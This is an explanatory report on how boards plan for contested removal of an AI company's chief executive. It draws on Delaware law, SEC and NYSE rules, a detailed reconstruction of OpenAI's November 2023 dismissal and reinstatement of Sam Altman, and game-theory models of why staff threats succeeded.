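# Succession and Contingency Planning for Removing an AI Company's Chief Executive

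## The power to remove a chief executive and the plans boards make for it

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company. It approves the largest decisions and leaves daily management to a chief executive, whom it appoints, pays, assesses and, if it loses confidence, dismisses. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, summarizes the board's job as "hire, evaluate, and fire the CEO" in Marketplace's *Why didn't Nvidia have a succession plan?* (2026).

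Succession planning is the preparation a board makes for the chief executive's departure. Most of it deals with departures that nobody disputes, such as retirement, illness or death. Dismissal is harder to plan for because the chief executive may fight to stay and others may support them. The best-known example in AI is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but on the fifth day it agreed to take him back. Any board that oversees a company building advanced AI may face the same decision, and would want to know what it could prepare beforehand to make a dismissal last.

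### How a board dismisses a chief executive

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose board dismissed Altman. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the founding charter) provides otherwise. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the whole board. On a six-member board, four directors could therefore hold a valid meeting and three of them could carry a decision. If all six attend, a decision takes four votes. Directors may join by telephone or video. They may also act without meeting, but by default every director must then consent in writing or electronically, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block their own removal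 this way by refusing consent.

The statute contains little about the dismissal itself. Under Section 142, each corporation decides in its bylaws or by board resolution which officers it has and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal", but the section does not specify who votes on removal. Bylaws usually give that vote to the board, and the board's general authority over the business also supports its power to remove officers. The board also fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide another method. A failure to elect officers does not dissolve the corporation, so directors can lawfully dismiss a chief executive before they have a replacement ready.

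A chief executive is often also a director, and dismissal as chief executive does not end the directorship. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause, though they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. A founder who controls most of the votes can use the same provision to remove the directors who voted for the dismissal. A certificate of incorporation may also give one director more votes than the others. At some founder-led companies, the board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive is therefore weak.

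### What it means for a removal to hold

If the board has the votes to remove the chief executive, its decision changes who may sign contracts, spend money and give instructions in the company's name, but it does not oblige anyone to keep working there. Engineers can resign, investors can withhold new money, and a business partner can offer the former chief executive a job. None of them can legally overturn the vote, but they can make it so damaging to the company that the directors reverse it themselves.

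In this report, a removal is a board's decision to end a chief executive's tenure. A chief executive who steps down because directors or investors demand it has resigned under pressure rather than been removed, even if everyone involved knows that removal was the alternative. A removal holds if the chief executive does not regain the post and the board is not replaced to settle the dispute. Altman's removal met neither condition, since he returned and three of the four remaining directors gave up their seats in the settlement.

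A removal does not hold if the directors have to hand their seats to the dismissed chief executive's allies, even if that person never returns. The company would have a new chief executive, but the old one's allies would control the board, and directors elsewhere would conclude that dismissing a popular founder means losing their own seats. Whether a removal holds is also separate from whether it was wise, because a foolish dismissal can last and one with excellent grounds can fail.

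### Succession plans and plans for a contested removal

People use "succession plan" for several kinds of preparation, and a board that has one kind may wrongly believe it has the others.

An emergency succession plan is a board-approved document for when a chief executive departs suddenly. It names who takes over immediately and sets out the steps to take in the first hours and days.

Long-term succession planning takes years. Directors work out what the company will need from its next permanent chief executive, then develop and assess candidates, normally with the current chief executive's help. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart describes boards working with the chief executive to give senior executives suitable experience, including exposure to the board, and holding the chief executive accountable for the process. Depending on the chief executive in this way is a weakness. Jill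 Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that good planning means letting other executives take responsibility and make decisions, and that a chief executive may not want to give up so much power. Pozner added that a founder can come to seem untouchable, particularly where the directors are early investors or have served for a long time. Both were discussing the chipmaker Nvidia, which reportedly had no clear succession plan when its co-founder Jensen Huang left for what turned out to be 11 days in November 2026.

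An interim chief executive has the full powers of the post for a limited time while the board looks for a permanent successor. A board can appoint one with or without a plan. Nvidia's board turned to Colette Kress, the chief financial officer. OpenAI's board turned to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and OpenAI (2023) announced her appointment together with a formal search for a permanent chief executive. Until the board fills the permanent post, a former chief executive who wants to come back can use the vacancy to seek reinstatement.

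A plan for a contested removal, in which the outgoing chief executive may resist, has the least in common with the other plans boards make.

Suppose a chief executive dies on a Friday night. The chair of the board takes out the emergency plan and rings the chief operating officer, who agreed a year ago to step in. By noon on Saturday she can sign contracts and speak for the company. The staff are shocked, and most want to help her. Partners send condolences and ask whom they should call. Nobody demands that the board justify itself, and there is no rival for the post.

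Now suppose the board dismisses the same chief executive that Friday and uses the same plan. The chief operating officer may owe him her career. She may refuse to take over, or take over and then work for his return. Employees want to know what he did. He can call every investor, and he may have an offer from a competitor who would gladly hire his team too. He may well know what is in the plan, because he helped to write it. The directors can no longer count on the cooperation that made the same steps work before.

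Directors who expect resistance therefore need things that an emergency plan can safely leave out. One is a pre-named successor, someone the board has chosen and who has agreed to take the job before anything is announced. The successor must agree to this particular situation, because a person willing to step in after a chief executive dies may not be willing to replace one who objects. The directors may also want to give advance notice by telling partners, investors or officials about the removal before it is public. And they need an explanation of the decision that they can give to staff and outsiders and stand by under questioning.

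### What listed companies must do

American rules on succession apply mainly to companies listed on a stock exchange, and they require fairly little. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must adopt and publish governance guidelines that address management succession. Their planning should include policies for choosing and reviewing the chief executive and for succession after an emergency or a retirement (NYSE, 2016). The rule does not mention contested dismissal, though a board could treat it as an emergency. Companies also do not have to publish a successor's name. The rule does not apply to Nvidia, whose shares trade on Nasdaq.

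Other NYSE rules may be more useful to a board that is losing confidence in its chief executive. Non-executive directors must meet regularly without management, so such a meeting need not alarm anyone. An independent committee must evaluate the chief executive's performance. The rules also make it easier for a director to fill in, because serving as interim chief executive does not by itself disqualify a director from being considered independent afterwards.

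The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt with succession planning chiefly as something shareholders may ask about. Its Rule 14a-8 governs when a company must put a shareholder's proposal to a vote. SEC staff used to let companies leave out proposals on chief executive succession because they considered hiring and firing to be ordinary business. They reversed that position in Staff Legal Bulletin 14E, *Shareholder Proposals* (2009), which describes succession planning as one of the board's key functions. The succession proposals typically asked boards to set criteria for the post, develop internal candidates and assess them formally. Companies could still leave out a proposal that tried to micromanage them. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a binding rule, and it does not require any board to have a plan.

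Even this limited power is now in doubt. Companies used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they could safely omit a shareholder proposal. The staff stopped answering such requests altogether in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). A month later the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's authority. If the SEC abolishes it, state law and each company's governing documents will determine what shareholders can put to a vote.

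The firmest duty is to disclose the removal afterward. A public company must report major developments to investors on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains that these include the retirement, resignation or termination of a chief executive and the appointment of a new one. For a dismissal, the deadline runs from the day the company notifies the executive, even if the employment ends later, according to an interpretation by SEC staff. The company must report the departure but does not have to give the board's reasons on the form. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, however, the company must briefly describe the disagreement.

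A fight over who runs a company can end before the four business days allowed for a filing are up. If these rules had covered OpenAI, the board would have had until Friday 24 November, allowing for Thanksgiving, to report that it had dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Altman was back by then, so a board that waited until the deadline to explain the dismissal would already have reversed it.

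OpenAI was a private company with no listed shares, so stock exchange rules on succession did not apply to it and it did not have to file a Form 8-K. The Delaware provisions on directors and officers do not require a succession plan either, so any preparation the board made was voluntary.

### OpenAI's structure and board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary, under the charity's control, that could raise money from investors and capped their profits. By November 2023 the subsidiary employed about 770 people. Microsoft, its main investor and its supplier of computing power, held a minority stake in the subsidiary but had no seat on the charity's board. That board had six members.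 Three worked at the company: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as the board noted in its statement announcing Altman's departure. OpenAI has since turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

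The three independent directors made up half of the six-member board and needed one more vote for a majority, which Sutskever provided. OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. This gave the board unusual freedom to act against one of its own members, since shareholders hold that power at an ordinary company. The four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive.

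Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors had no comparable vote. The parent was a charity, which has no shareholders, and a stake in its subsidiary gave investors no say over who sat on the parent's board. The founders had designed the structure to keep investors from taking control, and legally it did. Anyone who wanted Altman back had to persuade the directors to give way.

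## The five days at OpenAI in November 2023

For almost two years, outsiders knew these events mainly from unnamed sources in the press and from the participants' own posts. Most of the participants then testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever in October 2025. In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard Sutskever, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in person, and watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, but the case concerned Musk's claims about the charity, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

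Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous tip, but the witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and Sutskever often said he could not remember. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The text messages that lawyers submitted as evidence are more reliable, and much of the account of Sunday and Tuesday below relies on them. Times are for San Francisco unless otherwise noted.

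### Thursday and Friday: the decision and the dismissal

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified in his deposition that "planning" would be the wrong word, because most of the directors had been friendly to Altman and removal did not seem feasible. Several directors then left in quick succession, which changed the balance of the board. Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for the board for about a year. The deposition supports only that he thought about removal for a year or more and wrote the memo after the independent directors asked for it.

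On Thursday 16 November, the four directors who wanted Altman out signed a document that ended his employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The board contacted Murati the same day. That night, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos*, one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman to ask him to join a video call on Friday. The directors had therefore decided on both the removal and the interim appointment before Altman knew either was under discussion. Until the call began, they could still have waited or raised their concerns with him privately, without having to reverse anything publicly.

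Altman told the jury that on Friday's call the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and declined to explain why. He said he was shocked and warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. He recalled telling them, "this is a terrible way to execute it," and said they replied that it was too late to stop. This account comes from *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), a live blog from the courtroom, so the quotations are from reporters' notes, not a transcript.

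The announcement was public by 12:40 p.m. Pacific time (3:40 p.m. Eastern), when Robison (2023) reported it for Fortune. Microsoft had learned of it about a minute before the public. Murati was now interim chief executive.

The board had prepared for Altman's departure but expected Brockman, the company's president, to stay on under her. Late that evening, he announced that he was quitting.

Altman testified that other people began to leave. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, were among the first. All three later came back, which allowed Altman to write that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee". His message was published on 29 November 2023 with one from Taylor, the new chairman.

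The directors also began hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling staff. McCauley testified that, according to these reports, the two men were saying, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She hadn't heard the calls herself, so her testimony is better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman and Brockman said.

### The weekend: talks about Altman's return

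Altman went to Brockman's house after the dismissal. He told the jury that he had been in a "fog of war" and very angry, and that he had wanted to stabilize the company. He had calls with directors about coming back and said he was willing to if conditions changed.

One of Altman's texts supports the claim that directors were willing to discuss his return. On the night the talks failed, he asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He may have made some exploratory conversations sound closer to an offer, but he wrote the text at the time, to someone who was in touch with the directors and could have corrected him.

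Murati was still formally interim chief executive, and on Saturday 18 November Microsoft said it remained committed to her and her team. But the executives she was meant to lead were arguing for Altman, her predecessor. Sutskever described a meeting, which he did not date, at which the executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, who like Sutskever was one of the four signatories of Thursday's document, answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly. He testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

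On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. Adam D'Angelo seems to have been the director looking hardest for a compromise. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", presumably a combination of directors and officers that both sides could accept. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to start on "plan b".

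In the same messages, Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. As interim chief executive, she could presumably hire staff, but only the board could reappoint Altman as chief executive, so the rehiring did not reverse his removal. It did leave the directors with an interim chief executive who was working against their decision.

By Sunday evening the board had roughly three choices: reach an agreement with Altman, keep Murati and hope she would come to support its decision, or find someone else to run the company. It was already pursuing the third, and its first candidate was the head of a competitor.

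### The merger talks with Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic after a disagreement over how to run an AI business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela had held senior jobs at OpenAI until 2020. By November 2023 Anthropic was selling Claude, a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, and the two companies were recruiting from the same small pool of researchers.

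Sutskever testified that the idea of Anthropic merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership came up on Saturday or Sunday, and certainly not on Monday. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

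Accounts conflict over who made the first approach about a merger. In 2023 The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, and that he quickly turned the job down. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

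The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputed Sutskever's account on social media once the deposition became public. The institute wrote that Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger, but he did not go that far in his testimony. Toner's own testimony, which Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in another part of the same live blog, confirms the main point. She said that the board discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive, and that she considered it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

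It is therefore well established that the directors considered the merger and that it came to nothing within a day or two. The people involved give conflicting accounts of who proposed it and how keen each director was. The failure of the merger left the board still without a permanent chief executive, and it had to find a second interim one.

### Sunday night: Emmett Shear replaces Murati

Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over about 14 hours as the talks broke down. Altman, who was not in the meeting with the directors, asked whether it was going "directionally good or bad". Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." He asked to join, but she told him the board did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She replied that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were convinced of their decision. She said they wanted a new chief executive, someone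 other than her, "in place tonight". When Altman asked who it was, she answered "rando twitch guy".

This was Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati added that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

Field puts the "directionally" exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning. That seems too late, because Murati was still speaking of an appointment to come "tonight", and the board chose Shear late on Sunday. The exhibit's timestamps may be in Coordinated Universal Time, which would put the exchange at around 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, before the board chose Shear. The order of the messages matters more than the hour, and nobody seems to dispute the order.

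The board also issued a statement that Sunday, standing by the removal and saying that Altman's behavior had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently this statement.

On Sunday night the directors confirmed Thursday's decision to remove Altman. They had rejected his return, at least on the terms available, and a merger with Anthropic was becoming unlikely or had already been ruled out. Shear replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for about two days. He had not spent the weekend asking for Altman back, but he was new to the company and had no team there.

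Within hours, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. OpenAI's board had probably appointed Shear before Microsoft acted, although Axios dates the hiring to 19 November and the announcement of Shear to 20 November. Nadella's post about the hiring already mentioned Shear as part of OpenAI's new leadership, and OpenAI's staff wrote on Monday that the board had replaced Murati within two days of its decision to remove Altman.

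Nadella said at the trial that he "just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band." What had begun as "a bunch of people leaving" had turned into talk of a new company, and he wanted Altman and Brockman at Microsoft rather than leading a competitor.

On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men now worked for Microsoft, but the jobs there were closer to a fallback. Altman was still negotiating his return to OpenAI on Tuesday, and he later thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". He told the jury that Microsoft's offer had tempted him because he could have made a great deal of money and had an easier life doing pure research.

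### Monday: the staff letter and Sutskever's signature

On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the directors to resign and threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. Nearly the whole staff eventually signed it, with Murati's name listed first.

The letter had existed for some hours before the board received it, and Altman knew about it. In the overnight texts, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She thought it would make no difference. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" so long as Altman did not have his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence).

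Early on Monday, after Sutskever signed, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" Murati replied, "It seems so," and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason. Sutskever said publicly the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

His later testimony was less contrite. WIRED reported in May 2026 that he stood by his role in the removal, and quoted him as saying of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed." The two positions are compatible, because a director can believe both that a chief executive deserved dismissal and that the company will not survive it. The testimony does not support the idea that he had changed his mind about Altman, though readers who know only the 2023 apology may assume so.

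Sutskever's change of side did not by itself change the board's decision. Four directors remained after Friday, so the other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, had a majority and could have kept Shear in place without him. They could also have removed Sutskever from the board under the bylaws. Sutskever needed two of the three to join him to bring Altman back by a vote of the full board.

By then Murati was trying to keep the staff together. She asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the combined team because she feared losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started his own AI company that year. In her recorded testimony, which Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom, she said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back.

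At the end of Monday, Altman had not been reinstated and Shear was still interim chief executive. The remaining directors could keep Shear and see how many employees actually left. They could resign outright, as the letter demanded, and lose any say in what came next. Or they could give up their seats in exchange for conditions on Altman's return. The talks now turned to this last option.

### Tuesday: the agreement and the new board

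On Tuesday 21 November the argument was mostly about who would sit on the new board. Altman asked Microsoft for ideas in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire described the thread after the court released an unredacted version.

The Microsoft executives suggested and rejected candidates for the board. Scott responded with a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to her and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Scott offered to leave Microsoft for six months and take a board seat himself, though he added that he was not really serious. Nadella gave the message a thumbs-down.

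Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had great influence over a charity's board even though it had no seat there. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The result fits Nadella's account fairly well. Lopatto (2026) noted during Nadella's testimony that of the 14 people Microsoft put forward, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, ever joined the board, and she did so later. But Altman was checking with Microsoft before he accepted a deal, which also gave it a kind of influence.

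By the evening Altman had proposed a three-member board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former U.S. Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but would not be a director. Smith worried that Summers was "so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman complained bluntly about the arrangement, but he wrote that he wanted to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

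OpenAI announced an agreement in principle just after 10 p.m. on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Some reports, including DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), give the date as Wednesday 22 November because of the difference in time zones. Gordon's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported the news at 1:51 a.m. Eastern time, which was 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco.

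The details took another week. On 22 November negotiations over a place for Microsoft or other large investors were reportedly still going on, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back*. On 29 November Altman formally returned and the company published the arrangements:

| Person or company | Position before 17 November | Position on 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, no board seat |
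| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | President, no board seat |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | No board seat, future role under discussion |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors | Left the board |
| Bret Taylor | None | Chairman |
| Larry Summers | None | Director |
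| Microsoft | No board seat | Non-voting observer |

Altman returned as chief executive, but not on all the terms he wanted. He and Brockman stayed off the board, one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat, and he had to accept an independent review of the events. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and in December chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Shear had held the post for about two days before the agreement, and Altman thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching it.

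The three-member board was temporary, since the new directors' first task was to recruit more members. Altman was excluded from it but regained a board seat in 2024.

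## Why staff could reverse the board's decision

OpenAI's directors took Sam Altman back because almost the entire staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and an AI company depends on researchers it cannot quickly replace. No court or shareholder forced them to, and on the day they agreed to his return, they still had the votes to keep Emmett Shear as chief executive. A plan for a contested removal has to stop a staff threat like this from building up, or leave the board able to withstand it.

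### The letter and its signatures

In their letter of 20 November, staff said the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that they also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of giving no evidence for its allegations against Altman. Neowin published the full text in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Staff wanted Altman and Brockman back, and every director to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, who later became chairman, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who did not join the board.

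The first reports on Monday gave about 500 signatures. Later that day, Fortune (2023) reported more than 700, out of some 770 employees. By the end of Monday there were 747, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody seems to have seriously disputed that nearly the whole company signed.

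The threat to resign was less definite than the number of signatures made it seem. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. They then promised to do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but they set no date, and nobody gave up a job by signing.

### Microsoft's job offer

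A threat to resign is only as strong as what people can get by leaving. OpenAI's researchers had plenty of individual options. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and Fortune reported that he extended the offer to employees whose U.S. visas might be at risk. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection, also invited them to apply. But a researcher who accepted one of these jobs might arrive without most of their colleagues. Microsoft was prepared to hire everyone and put them back under Altman and Brockman, so employees could leave without breaking up their teams.

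Microsoft had begun preparing before the letter was written. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday, according to court records that GeekWire examined. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the equity they had not yet earned.

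OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had given Altman and Nadella a similar estimate. He wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested stake, according to a passage from The Information quoted in Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Divided evenly among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though the actual holdings were very uneven. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

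Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit in large numbers and he did not want recruiters to poach them. Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports both statements, and both may be right. Kevin Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, so some were willing to leave, apparently before Microsoft made any public offer. The offer then gave everyone else a reason to believe that many more would leave.

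Microsoft's offer was still vague when nearly everyone signed. On Monday, staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions, but Scott did not publicly promise to match their compensation until Tuesday morning, according to Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend*.

### The $86 billion share sale

OpenAI's staff also had money at risk. Part of their pay came as rights to a share of future profits, which most people called equity. These rights did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees relied on tender offers, which are arranged sales to investors.

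The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That was roughly three times the April valuation of $27–29 billion reported in ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion*. The sale was in its final stages and due to close as early as December.

Altman's dismissal put the share sale in doubt almost at once. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they now expected either no sale or a lower price. That night, The Information updated the article, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, to report that the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, after the talks had failed, Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, judged the deal "effectively dead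 on arrival." After Altman returned, the sale was going ahead again at the same valuation, as The Information reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Employees almost certainly saw that their sale was tied to his job.

The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and perhaps more. That is about 4 percent of Lightcap's $25 billion, so most of the staff's equity would have remained unsold even after the sale, but the sale would soon have given them money they could spend. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, a SemiAnalysis commentary written during the crisis, estimated that the sale was worth $10 million or more to each key employee.

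### How each employee's choice depends on the others

For most employees, the best choice between staying and leaving depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. An engineer who leaves alone gives up valuable equity and gains nothing, but if everyone else leaves, staying means having a job at an empty company.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of decision by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, even though the crowd's opinions would be almost the same.

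At OpenAI, Brockman and three senior researchers quit on Friday without waiting for Microsoft's offer, so their thresholds for leaving were at or near zero. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. He may have been right about many of them, but people with no strong feelings about Altman may still leave if their colleagues are leaving.

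Economists call this a coordination game. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that when all their colleagues stay, each employee values staying at $4 million if the share sale goes ahead and $3 million if the buyers cancel it. That value falls in proportion to departures, so it halves if half the staff leave.

An ordinary job elsewhere is worth $0.6 million to each employee, after allowing for the equity they give up. A mass job offer that replaces most of that equity is worth $2.4 million if they fully believe it. If they see a 50% chance that the new employer will pay for the equity, the offer is worth $1.5 million.

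For an employee who half believes the offer after the sale has collapsed, leaving is worth $1.5 million. If she expects 30 percent of her colleagues to leave, staying is worth $2.1 million, so she should stay. If she expects 70 percent to leave, staying is worth only $0.9 million, so she should leave. She is indifferent at 50 percent. In general, if *V* is the value of staying when nobody leaves and *L* is the value of leaving, she should leave when she expects more than a fraction 1 − *L*/*V* of the staff to leave.

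| Invented situation | *V* | *L* | Expected departures above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs elsewhere, share sale goes ahead | $4.0 million | $0.6 million | 85% |
| Ordinary jobs elsewhere, no share sale | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | 80% |
| Mass offer half believed, no share sale | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | 50% |
| Mass offer fully believed, share sale goes ahead | $4.0 million | $2.4 million | 40% |
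| Mass offer fully believed, no share sale | $3.0 million | $2.4 million | 20% |

In every row, an employee does best to stay if all her colleagues stay and to leave if they all leave, so both outcomes are stable. The job offer makes a mass departure much easier to start. Without it, she should leave only if she expects 80 percent of her colleagues to leave, but a fully believed offer lowers that threshold to 20 percent.

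The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out which outcome to expect in a similar game, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). Their players were speculators who profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell it too. Morris and Shin showed that only one outcome can remain when everyone has slightly different information. A person who is exactly undecided then cannot tell whether most others are keener or more reluctant to take part, and should treat every level of participation as equally likely. In the example, that makes staying worth half of *V* on average. Staff therefore leave if *L* is more than half of *V*, that is, if the figure in the last column is below 50 percent. They stay in the first two rows and leave in the last two, and the middle row is balanced.

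A clear public signal can make both outcomes possible again if everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it, and the signal may then decide between them. Mira Murati's name at the top of the staff letter was such a signal, because it showed that the board's own first choice to run the company was siding with Altman. Toner made a similar point in testimony that Field reported, saying that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind" and held back after the dismissal until she could tell which side was winning.

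### Why signing is easier than leaving

An employee might sign the letter without any intention of going to Microsoft. In the example, if the board reverses its decision, nobody leaves, the sale goes ahead and each employee has $4 million. If it doesn't, an employee has at most $3 million. Everyone therefore gains at least $1 million from a reversal, including people who would never leave, so it makes sense for them to sign as long as their signature might help and would do them little harm.

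Signing carries little risk, and the risk falls as more employees sign. The first few signatories could be punished if the board wins, but by the seven-hundredth signature the risk is almost gone, because no board can dismiss nearly all its staff. By then it may be riskier not to sign, since Altman might return and notice whose names were missing.

Resigning is riskier than signing. An employee who resigns gives up a salary and equity for a promise from another company, and may have a visa or a mortgage that depends on the job. In the middle row of the table, all the employees would sign, but afterwards all of them might stay or all of them might leave, so the board cannot predict which will happen from the number of signatures.

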